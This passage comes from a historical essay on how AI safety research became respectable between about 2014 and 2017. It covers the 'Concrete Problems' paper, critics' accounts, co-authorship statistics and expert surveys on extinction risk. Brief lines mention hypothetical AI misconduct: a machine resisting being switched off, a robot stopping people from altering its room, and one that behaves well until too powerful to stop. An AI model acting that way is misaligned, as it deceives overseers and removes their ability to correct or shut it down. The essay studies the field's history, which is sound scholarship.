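where d measures how far the present state of the room, s, is from its starting state, s₀, and λ sets how much this matters. If breaking the vase costs 5 points, the short route is now worth only 5 and the robot goes round.

But a person who walks in and moves a chair also changes the room, so the robot has a reason to stop her. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room instead with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing can be harmful too, though, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having the power to affect things, but it might then smash the vase at once to remove the option of breaking it later.

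A robot that stops people from moving the furniture poses a milder version of the problem posed by a machine that won't let anyone switch it off. A student could work on the furniture problem without having any opinion about superintelligence. The paper mentions the off switch only in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

Amodei and colleagues openly kept their distance from Bostrom. They cited his book as an example of discussion about "extreme scenarios", which they thought was unnecessary and could become imprecise. They covered FHI and MIRI in a short paragraph headed "Futurist Community", and described MIRI's work as "more philosophical" than their own. Their personal ties were closer. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the 2015 letter, and an FLI grant supported Christiano. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Dewey and Toby Ord,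 who had both worked at FHI.

The reasons for the paper's tone are on record. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the blog post that launched the paper, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". In an FLI interview that August, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei said he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking. But he believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that people were already building, because they could test their ideas on them and learn from the results. He called his difference with the long-term advocates "tactical", and thought that the paper's five problems would produce some of Bostrom's scenarios if they occurred in a machine more powerful than people.

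Amodei was defending a research method, and nothing he said in the interview shows that he adopted it for appearances. His interviewer, Seth Baum, who ran an institute that studied global catastrophes, was more interested in the paper's effect on readers and called it a "clever solution" that could appeal to both camps.

### Whom it won over

According to Amodei, Oren Etzioni, the best-known sceptic, approved of the paper and told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought Etzioni had been doubtful earlier largely because nobody had explained how to work on the problem. The press was also kinder to the paper than it had been to the letter, and MIT Technology Review's *Could machines become so intelligent and powerful they pose a threat* described Google as trying to "carve out a middle way". Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper,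 so he had reason to present it favourably. But he also said he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on such problems, and Yudkowsky probably could not have said that about his own work in 2008.

Three months after the paper appeared, Etzioni attacked Bostrom's book in *MIT Technology Review*. The milder wording had won his support for the research without changing his opinion of superintelligence. Conn noticed the same division at the four White House symposia that year, where speakers insisted that long-term concerns did not need attention and then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias.

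In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They urged their colleagues to turn Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot must not harm people, into something a computer could follow. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote the warning, and Amodei and colleagues list the proposal among earlier calls for safety research. AI risk stayed on the fringe even though respected insiders had raised it in modest, technical language more than 20 years earlier, so mild wording alone was not enough. In 1994 deep learning had not yet taken off, and the famous endorsers and donors of 2014 and 2015 were not yet asking what the field was doing about safety. By 2015 researchers were under some pressure to respond, and the letter gave them a response that most could accept.

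### Gleiberman's suspicion

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks the new vocabulary hid an unchanged purpose. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) starts with the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s, who were mostly libertarian and wildly optimistic about technology. By the late 1990s this reputation was hurting members who wanted academics and politicians to take them seriously. One of these members, James Hughes, advised the movement in a 2002 strategy document to stress safety and fairness if it wanted public support.

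In Gleiberman's account, the transhumanists then shifted from optimism to warning about the dangers of superintelligence, while still promoting its creation, and "Friendly AI" became "AI safety". She calls this inoculation, which means admitting a project's faults in advance to protect it from criticism. She believes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, later carried the same programme into the mainstream.

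Gleiberman's best evidence is a 2003 paper by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom begins with the benefits of settling space and estimates that doing so one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. He then reasons that a catastrophe that ruled out settlement altogether would prevent far more lives than any delay, so people who want to maximise welfare should put reducing existential risk first. His call for caution therefore follows from a very ambitious hope. Gleiberman also quotes him as saying that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

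She is right that the leading advocates wanted superintelligence. The letter fits her account in one respect, since its signatories asked how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, without asking whether to build it. This probably made the letter more acceptable to researchers, who could agree with all of it and continue their work.

In other respects the letter is a poor fit for Gleiberman's argument that talk of catastrophe helped bring the programme into the mainstream, because FLI removed the catastrophe and restored the optimism, with a sentence about ending disease and poverty. Gleiberman's argument fits the early 2000s better than 2015. Hughes's document shows that one transhumanist recommended a change of image, not that Tegmark or Russell followed his advice 13 years later. Yudkowsky may have started talking about danger because he thought about the problem and became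 frightened. If he did it to look respectable, it backfired, because warnings of extinction made academics avoid him for over a decade.

A simpler explanation for the mixture of topics is also possible: the people involved cared about more than one thing. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), writing as director of the Cambridge centre, described the priorities as technical, legal and economic. The sections on law and jobs are too detailed to be padding. They cover a basic income, better economic statistics than GDP, and how to define an autonomous weapon precisely enough to ban it. FLI also organised a separate letter on autonomous weapons that July, which it is unlikely to have done if it had included the subject only to disguise other concerns. Some organisers may still have cared most about superintelligence and welcomed having the other topics alongside it.

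### What it cost

The first drawback was the ambiguity that had puzzled GiveWell. The letter cites the priorities document only for examples, so signing it did not commit anyone to any particular item. Advocates of work on superintelligence could therefore cite the 8,000 signatories as supporters, but sceptics could just as fairly say that the signatories had asked for safer cars.

Advocates might also have complained that the milder texts watered down their case. Amodei said that people who worried about long-term risk had received his paper well, though he was not a neutral judge. In 2026 Alfour did complain that AI policy organisations care too much about respectability, but his complaint was about how they talk to politicians.

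In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of a machine that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does not list this danger separately among its five problems, and nobody could have tested it on the systems of the time. If researchers study only what they can test, they will tend to overlook dangers that appear only in more capable machines, which were the dangers that first worried the advocates.

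The strong claim that had been left out returned in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which presents many of its projects as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015. People who came in through the mild document could still move on to the alarming version.

Relations with researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, have been harder to repair. The 2015 priorities document had included some of their concerns, discussing privacy and warning that the losses from automation might fall unequally "along lines of race, class, and gender". Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but listed these among "related problems" and focused their paper on accidents.

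The two groups can see the same failure differently. Google's photo software, for example, had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei told Baum that this was partly a case of distributional shift, because the training pictures had shown mostly white people, and that the program should have detected that its input was unfamiliar. A researcher in AI ethics would be more likely to ask why the company had collected such pictures and who had checked the product before release.

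*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller, describes two complaints that keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes in a program. The milder texts played down the scenarios behind the first complaint, but that won't reassure a critic who shares Gleiberman's suspicion. Such a critic will hear "AI safety" as a polite name for the same scenarios and trust it less for being polite.

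To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. They classed 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics and only 609 as both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if they had chosen partners without regard to camp. The rate for each camp was lower, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a collaboration between camps counts once in the total but against each camp's rate.

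The division is real, but the 83.1 percent figure makes it look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller class just over half of those authors as mixed, yet their three percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one of the two camps. They seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to a camp, and both choices hide people in the middle. They also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few individuals, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent.

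A better sign of separation is that five steps of co-authorship connect only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. But specialists in most subjects write mainly with one another, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare these two camps with any other neighbouring fields. Their data also begin four years after "Concrete Problems", too late to show whether its wording, or that of the 2015 letter, pushed the camps apart.

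## Whom or what do participants and scholars credit?

In Roytburg and Miller's brief account of AI safety's origins, philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the concern, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned it into a technical programme, and effective altruism heavily influenced its later direction. Participants in the events of 2015 give most weight to other causes, and later critics to still others.

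### Participants at the time

In a July 2015 post for MIRI, Nate Soares recalled arriving at a conference in Puerto Rico that January ready to answer people who denied that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He expected that some people would one day call the conference the birthplace of alignment as a field.

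Soares's surprise is better evidence than his verdict, because he worked on the problem for a living and had good reason to know what AI researchers thought of it, yet he misjudged the guests. His mistake would make sense if many of them had kept their interest to themselves, but also if FLI had invited unusually sympathetic researchers. The consensus can't have gone very deep, since Selman told the same guests that researchers didn't agree on what to do.

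Soares also credits *Superintelligence*, which he says Musk, Gates and Altman readily cite as a guide to the questions people should ask about AI. He tells MIRI's long-time backers that much of the momentum can plausibly be traced back, "by one path or another", to early summits, blogs and research. This is hard to test, because one can connect almost anything that happened in 2015 to some earlier conversation. His best evidence is that FLI's research priorities document cites MIRI's past work extensively. MIRI had also written a set of overview papers for the conference. Its years of work gave researchers something to read once they were interested, but this doesn't show that it made them interested.

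The fundraiser that began the day after the post brought in $632,011, MIRI's largest total up to then. In MIRI (2016), a review of the year, chief operating officer Malo Bourgon writes that MIRI saw interest rising in 2014, and that the response to Bostrom's book and FLI's conference then led to further growth. On this account, the conference sped up a change that had already begun, which fits Selman's description of his colleagues better than a sudden turn in January does.

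FLI's own review of 2015 opens with a Washington Post article from 27 December. According to Conn, the article argued that 2015 was the year the "beneficial AI movement" went mainstream, and FLI was grateful to have helped. However, passages quoted in *The AI Anxiety*, on the technology news site Slashdot, call the topic "rife with speculation and perhaps a whiff of hysteria" and recommend worrying about "superstupidity" instead. Conn's reading may be accurate, since a newspaper can report that a movement has become mainstream and still doubt its claims, but it presents a sceptical article as a compliment. Four days before the review, Conn (2015), in *Who's In Control?*, had praised the same article for asking whether people fully control their technology, and had complained that the press often overlooked dangers as ordinary as an error in an algorithm.

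The review is a list of FLI's achievements, so it credits FLI. Besides the conference, the letter and the grants, it includes an open letter by economists and business leaders, which the conference had inspired, and a London event on AI safety whose audience included many members of Parliament. Bostrom appears several times as a speaker, but Conn doesn't mention his book.

By the end of that year, people were already arguing about who deserved credit or blame. Robert Atkinson, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, attributed the new concern to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the year's growth in funding, research and discussion reflected a "growing altruistic focus of AI researchers". Their reply mattered for the subject's standing because a concern looks more like professional responsibility,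 and less like a scare, when it starts among researchers rather than enemies of technology. It also flattered the researchers they wanted to recruit. Their account gives little credit to Yudkowsky, who had spent more than a decade trying to interest those researchers in the subject.

### Looking back from 2024

In his history of FHI, written the year Oxford closed the institute, Sandberg spreads the credit more widely than MIRI or FLI did in 2015. He says Bostrom's book helped spark a global conversation, calls FLI's two conferences influential, and notes that progress in machine learning surprised even people in the field. He also gives a cause few others mention, which is that FHI's researchers began regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there, partly to answer AI practitioners' doubts. He thinks this helped make the field credible.

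The dates limit how much this can explain. MIRI's review includes two AI conference papers that Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-wrote. "Corrigibility", about machines that let people correct them, went to a workshop at AAAI's 2015 conference, when FLI's letter was already out. "Safely Interruptible Agents" went to a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2016. Papers like these may have mattered more in 2016 and 2017. Specialists judge the work itself before a conference accepts a paper, whereas people who sign a letter agree only that the subject deserves study.

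In Sandberg's account, FHI's funding rose after *Superintelligence* succeeded, but there might have been no FHI without James Martin, a writer on computing whose role Sandberg says "cannot be overstated". Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Sandberg says the school provided 60 percent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin, an insurance company, provided 20 percent. So long-term funding helped to produce the book, though most of it did not come from Silicon Valley. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

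Sandberg naturally writes from FHI's perspective. He describes the institute as a greenhouse where neglected subjects could grow until others were ready to take them over. This picture is flattering, and it fits AI safety well because AI safety succeeded. He is modest about the rest, saying that for many of FHI's topics its associates elsewhere did "the lion's share of field building". A photo caption also misdates the Puerto Rico conference to January 2016, though the main text has the right year.

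Three journalists have covered parts of the story in books, and their choice of main characters favours different causes. Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) follows the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) is about Hinton and the other builders of deep learning, and the companies that competed to hire them. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is about OpenAI. Following bloggers tends to lead a writer to emphasise the role of ideas, while reporting on a company draws attention to money and ambition.

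### What the scholars studied

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people working on AI safety form and sustain what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), examines community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, the writing of research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography and reports that they found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and noted how much a fairly small group influences policy. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a university centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, members keep their influence on debates about AI by taking jobs throughout the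 technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

This could describe part of what happened in 2015. According to Conn's review, Musk, Russell, Soares and Bostrom sat on one panel that July, at an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters. But Ahmed and her colleagues trace the community to the early 2000s and say that its ideas entered the mainstream only recently, helped in 2022 by donations from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The years from 2014 to 2017 fall between those two points. A close network also better explains how an idea spreads among its members than why an outsider, such as the president of AAAI, would sign a letter.

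Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, emphasise ideology and wealth. Their 2024 paper groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, from transhumanism to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they used writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that these ideologies descend from the eugenics movement and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, with tens of billions of dollars from sympathetic billionaires. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper from Gebru's institute, charges that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm its systems cause.

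That is mainly an explanation of why companies try to build such machines, so it would be unfair to fault it for not also explaining AI risk's new standing. Transhumanists had been promoting their ideas since the late 1980s, and Thiel had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for years. Their influence can help explain how the subject survived until 2014, but not why researchers changed their behaviour then.

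Most of the money also came later. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an unofficial retelling, lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel for Yudkowsky's institute and $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies for Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Its 25-entry timeline goes from the events of 2014 straight to the founding of OpenAI and doesn't mention the Puerto Rico conference.

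Gebru's memories are more useful for understanding the period than the theory is. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Torres, she said that the people who worried about superintelligence had once been "fringe", and that many people in the field laughed when Musk talked about AI and the devil. She could ignore the worriers then, she said, but over the previous few years they had come to dominate the funding. Gebru dislikes the movement, which gives her a reason to say that it bought its way in, but her account of the laughter matches what Ng and others told reporters at the time. She also dates the real change to well after 2017, at least for someone in her part of the field.

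Torres was a longtermist for many years and knows the community well, but also has a quarrel with it. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs it covers as only loosely connected. This seems right for 2015, since Dietterich, Selman and Mitchell did not have to share a view about the far future to go to Puerto Rico.

In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential risk. They narrowed the 233 results to 81 papers by removing duplicates and screening the rest, and at least two of the three reviewers read each paper. In those papers, they found bold claims with little support, definitions that treat AI as a kind of person, and little attention to companies, infrastructure or politics.

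Bareis and colleagues suggest that the subject succeeded partly because "well-acclaimed scientists" among its proponents give it "considerable legitimacy and media attention", and partly because its frightening scenarios attract notice as hype does. Both remarks come from the introduction, and the review of 81 papers doesn't test them. The scientists they name, including Hinton and Bengio, signed statements in 2023, well after the period in question. The sample also omits much of what people were reading in 2014, because Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's blog posts aren't journal articles. Bareis and colleagues chose journals to judge the argument where it should be most rigorous, but that choice makes their study a poor guide to how the argument spread.

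Unlike these three projects, Galanos studied 2014–2017 directly, tracing press statements from 2014 to 2018 into government documents. Gleiberman is strongest on the decades before. The table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Position | Causes credited | Evidence | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares for MIRI, 2015 | Director of an early advocacy and research group | Puerto Rico, Bostrom's book, years of groundwork | Attended the conference | About to ask readers for money |
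| Conn for FLI, 2015 | Writer for the organisers | FLI's conference, letter and grants | FLI's own activities and press coverage | Celebrates FLI's work |
| Sandberg, 2024 | Long-serving FHI researcher | The book, conferences, publishing at AI venues, technical progress, patient funding | Memory, documents, colleagues' comments | Loyalty and hindsight |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2024 | Outside scholars | Close networks, forums, careers, prizes, donations | Study of four kinds of activity | Chose a community that had already succeeded |
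| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Critics, one a former longtermist | Ideology and billionaires' money | Leaders' writings, reporting, histories | Oppose the effort to build general AI |
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | Outside scholars of technology | Acclaimed scientists and dramatic scenarios | 81 papers, which do not test these causes | Think the scenarios lack support |

The critical accounts are less independent than they look. Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, thought that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limited what people could say in computer science publications. An issue with that theme was likely to attract papers about power and wealth. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites the two papers together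 when it argues that AI safety's focus on catastrophe has shaped companies' safety policies and left out harms to Black people. The insiders aren't independent of one another either, since MIRI, FLI and FHI shared guests, donors and advisers.

### Why insiders and critics disagree

The disagreement arises partly because Soares and Gebru were explaining different events: Soares, why AI researchers in 2015 would discuss AI risk after avoiding it a year earlier, and Gebru, why she could no longer get away from it in 2023. FLI's first round of grants totaled about $7 million, whereas Anthropic alone raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, according to Globaia. Money could easily have been a minor cause of the change Soares described and a major cause of the one Gebru described.

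They also judge the argument differently. Someone who finds Bostrom's reasoning sound won't be surprised that people accepted it after hearing it properly, and will credit the occasions when they heard it, while someone who finds it baseless needs another reason why clever people took it up, most obviously money and prestige. Neither explanation easily accounts for the years before 2014, when Yudkowsky's writings and Thiel's money won over few AI researchers.

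Participants and scholars also see different evidence. Grants, job titles and lists of signatures are public, so a scholar can collect them years later. What people said on the beach in Puerto Rico is mostly lost, partly because FLI's rules kept it private. A historian who relies on public records will therefore find plenty of evidence of money and fame but little of the conversations that guests remember. I suspect this difference matters more than either side's motives.

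People can classify even the same fact differently. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) lists "high-profile endorsements" of AI safety from Russell and Bostrom, along with interest from philanthropic organisations and regular workshops at the big conferences. To Soares or Sandberg, Bostrom was one of the argument's main developers rather than an endorser. But a computer scientist who hadn't read *Superintelligence* and knew only that an Oxford professor had written it would have taken the book as an endorsement.

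Insiders and critics agree about a good deal. Nearly all of them credit Bostrom's writing, including one of his harshest readers. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) thinks that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted and never explains how it would emerge. He nevertheless calls Bostrom's publications "instrumental in establishing the field of existential risk studies", and says that they won praise in the technology world and in some academic circles. Grba thinks this was because they suited the industry's view of itself, while Sandberg thinks they were good work. Grba would presumably rather not give Bostrom credit, so his agreement is stronger evidence of Bostrom's influence than more praise from Oxford would be.

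Nobody seriously disputes that the community was small, closely connected and dependent on a few donors, such as Martin in 2005 and Musk in 2015. Sandberg reports that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round of grants. Insiders regard this as support for people who were right early, while critics regard it as friends paying friends, and the record of payments is consistent with both views.

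Progress in AI itself gets surprisingly little attention from either side. Sandberg counts it as a factor and Bareis and colleagues mention it in passing, but Soares's post does not mention it. Advocates who had been worried since 2000 may not have thought of deep learning as the reason for anyone's worry, because it wasn't the reason for theirs. Critics who think companies exaggerate their systems' abilities have little wish to say that those systems were impressive enough to change minds. Selman was an exception, since he credited machine perception in his Puerto Rico talk.

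## Was the respectability real or superficial?

By 2017 AI researchers could discuss AI risk in public with little risk to their reputations, but what people say in public is poor evidence of what they think. In Granovetter's model, a crowd's behaviour can change without anyone in it changing their mind, and Alexander left Asilomar unsure whether the agreement he saw was real. A confidential questionnaire is better evidence of belief because colleagues never see the answers. How much work people did on AI risk and whether their interest lasted are also useful evidence.

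### What researchers said in confidence

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before AI risk had gained much respectability. Etzioni polled senior AI researchers in March 2016, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives his question and results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences.

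| Survey | People invited | Replies | Estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549, in four groups | 170 (31%) | 18% on average; 8% among the most-cited AI authors |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 193 Fellows of AAAI | 80 (41%) | No question about this |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 (21%) | 5% (median) |

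Both estimates in the table are conditional. Respondents to the earlier survey had to assume that machines would one day match people at most jobs, and respondents to the later one had to assume that machines would one day beat people at every task.

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as about one in three, but that estimate depends heavily on who answered. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on general AI, who on average gave an existential catastrophe a 24 percent chance. Members of the Greek AI association gave it 6 percent. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for criticizing AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who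 had not replied, and only three then did.

Even so, 8 percent is a lot for a danger that most of the field supposedly thought absurd. It comes from only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors, but if all the others had answered zero, the average would still have been above 2 percent. The two philosophers also found a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported the following year. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. A good many specialists were therefore prepared to take the danger seriously in a poll more than 40 years before they could comfortably do so at a conference.

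Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt in which Russell restates Omohundro's argument and compares it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. About 70 percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11 percent said the problem wasn't real. But 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 28 percent thought it was as valuable and about 8 percent thought it was more valuable. Researchers who think the problem is important but the work less valuable won't mock colleagues for studying AI risk, but they won't join them either.

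Nearly half of the respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only about one in nine wanted it lower. This endorsement was weaker than it sounds because the question defined such research broadly. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the four examples respondents were given: long-term existential risk, making machine learning easier for people to interpret, formal verification and public policy. Respondents could therefore favor more safety research only because they wanted to understand, for example, why a program mislabels photographs.

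Katja Grace, who compiled that page, had wondered whether the worried researchers people heard from were "a loud minority" or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". She read the results as broad support for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. Her reading fits the answers about Russell's argument, but half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The survey team also asked respondents to name the most important misunderstanding behind public concern about AI. Of the 74 who named one, 13 said people underestimate how far away general AI is, and 11 mentioned the idea that AI would control or come into conflict with people.

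Only about a fifth of the authors replied, so the results could overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, which should have reduced this bias. If researchers who thought Russell's problem important were twice as likely to reply, their true share would be 35/(35 + 30), or 54 percent, instead of 70. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44 percent. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of a later survey in the series, thought an effect of three times implausibly large and would have been surprised by two.

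Eminent researchers were under-represented as well. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500 for a sample of non-respondents, and had spent fewer years in the field. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although the non-respondents had about two-thirds more citations.

None of this shows that beliefs changed between 2014 and 2017. The 8 percent from 2013 is an average, which a few very worried people can raise, while the 5 percent from 2016 is a median, the middle answer. The respondents and definitions also differed. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical across surveys so that readers can compare the results, but its first survey came after most of the events that might have changed people's minds.

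### More than 25 years away

Etzioni published his poll in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the Fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. None of the 80 chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni counted the last two groups as placing it beyond the foreseeable horizon, which gave the 92 percent figure that BioEdge, a bioethics news site, repeated. One Fellow wrote that superintelligence would probably take centuries, "But not never", and another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

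In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked respondents only for a date and inferred from their answers that they saw no threat. Russell, one of the best-known worriers in the field, had himself answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as evidence that the field was not worried. Bostrom might well have given the same answer, because he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

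Choosing a single date also hides the probability a researcher gives to other dates. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. She has to tick "more than 25 years", because that is much more likely. But her figures still imply a 2 percent chance of catastrophe within 25 years, and further risk after that, so she might reasonably want somebody to work on the problem.

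How much the date matters depends on how long preparation would take. In a 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser and his co-author said they wanted research to start because it would probably need several decades, as with climate change, not because they expected human-level machines within two decades. If safety takes 30 years of work and the machines arrive in 40, researchers must begin within ten years. But if nobody can do useful work until the design of such machines is clearer, starting early gains very little. That would have been a better argument for Etzioni, although his poll could not test it. The 63 percent who told Grace and colleagues that other problems were more valuable to work on may have had something like it in mind.

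Dafoe and Russell overstated their own case a little. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 of those researchers replied, so half is about 15 people, and "on balance bad" might mean mass unemployment. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, but people can expect something to happen eventually without thinking it inevitable.

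In his response that November, Etzioni said that people should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that his article had offered some. He did not explain why an event more than 25 years away would not be a threat. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and had already written to Bostrom to apologise. The apology is a small sign of Bostrom's standing, since people seldom apologise to someone they consider a crank.

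### What people did

People can believe AI risk is serious without working on it, so one test of whether the respectability was real is how many people changed what they worked on. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post from February 2017, estimates what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligence. The estimated total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. FHI and MIRI did nearly all of the work in 2014, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had a programme of some kind.

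There were still very few AI safety researchers. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, and Google's DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, also part of Google, each had the equivalent of one and a half at most. The four organisations therefore had no more than 14 between them, whereas Grace and colleagues found 1,634 authors at two machine learning conferences in a single year. The total of 14 leaves out the academics whom FLI was funding and the new centre at Berkeley, but most of them divided their time between safety and other work.

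Spending probably grew faster than the amount of work. The estimate is based on a cost of $300,000 a year for each researcher in a company, and several important people had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI. Such moves raise spending on AI safety without adding anyone to the field. The estimate also includes only people who said they were working on AI safety. Computer scientists who had been verifying programs for decades might have been doing equally relevant research, and nobody knows how much of it to include.

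Papers are harder to count than salaries. Roytburg and Miller's database starts in 2020, and a count for earlier years would face the same problem of deciding what to include. Workshops are easier to count, and AAAI, IJCAI and NIPS all held events on AI safety in 2015. But a workshop needs only a few organisers and a room, and a big conference hosts dozens, so these events are limited evidence of respectability.

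Who was involved matters more than these totals. In 2014 a young researcher who wanted to work on AI risk full-time had few options besides MIRI and FHI. By the end of 2016 she could do so at two of the most admired companies in her field. AI Impacts' list of new academic centres for technical safety research also includes a forthcoming one under Yoshua Bengio. A year earlier, Bengio had told a reporter that people grossly overestimated AI's progress. He was now prepared to put his name to the work, though that didn't require him to share Bostrom's fears.

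AAAI's official position was similarly divided. In 2016 the White House invited public comment on AI policy, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces some of the 161 replies. In its reply, AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and blamed the press and prominent people from other fields for spreading the idea. It also asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and described losing control of AI systems as no different from losing control of other autonomous machines. So the field's main professional society accepted AI safety as a proper subject for research while rejecting the scenario that had led people like Yudkowsky to it.

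Other replies came from unexpected places. A writer from Boeing warned that machines with general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public money could help researchers start early on machines that learn what their users value, and a reply from Google's research company X endorsed the list of topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI on the grounds that they depended on machines becoming conscious, but neither Omohundro's argument nor Russell's depends on that.

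### What the White House concluded

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Science and Technology Council published on 12 October 2016, describes the feared outcome as a world in which people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But it recommends that such concerns have "little impact on current policy". The council thought general AI was at least decades away, and noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries in the future.

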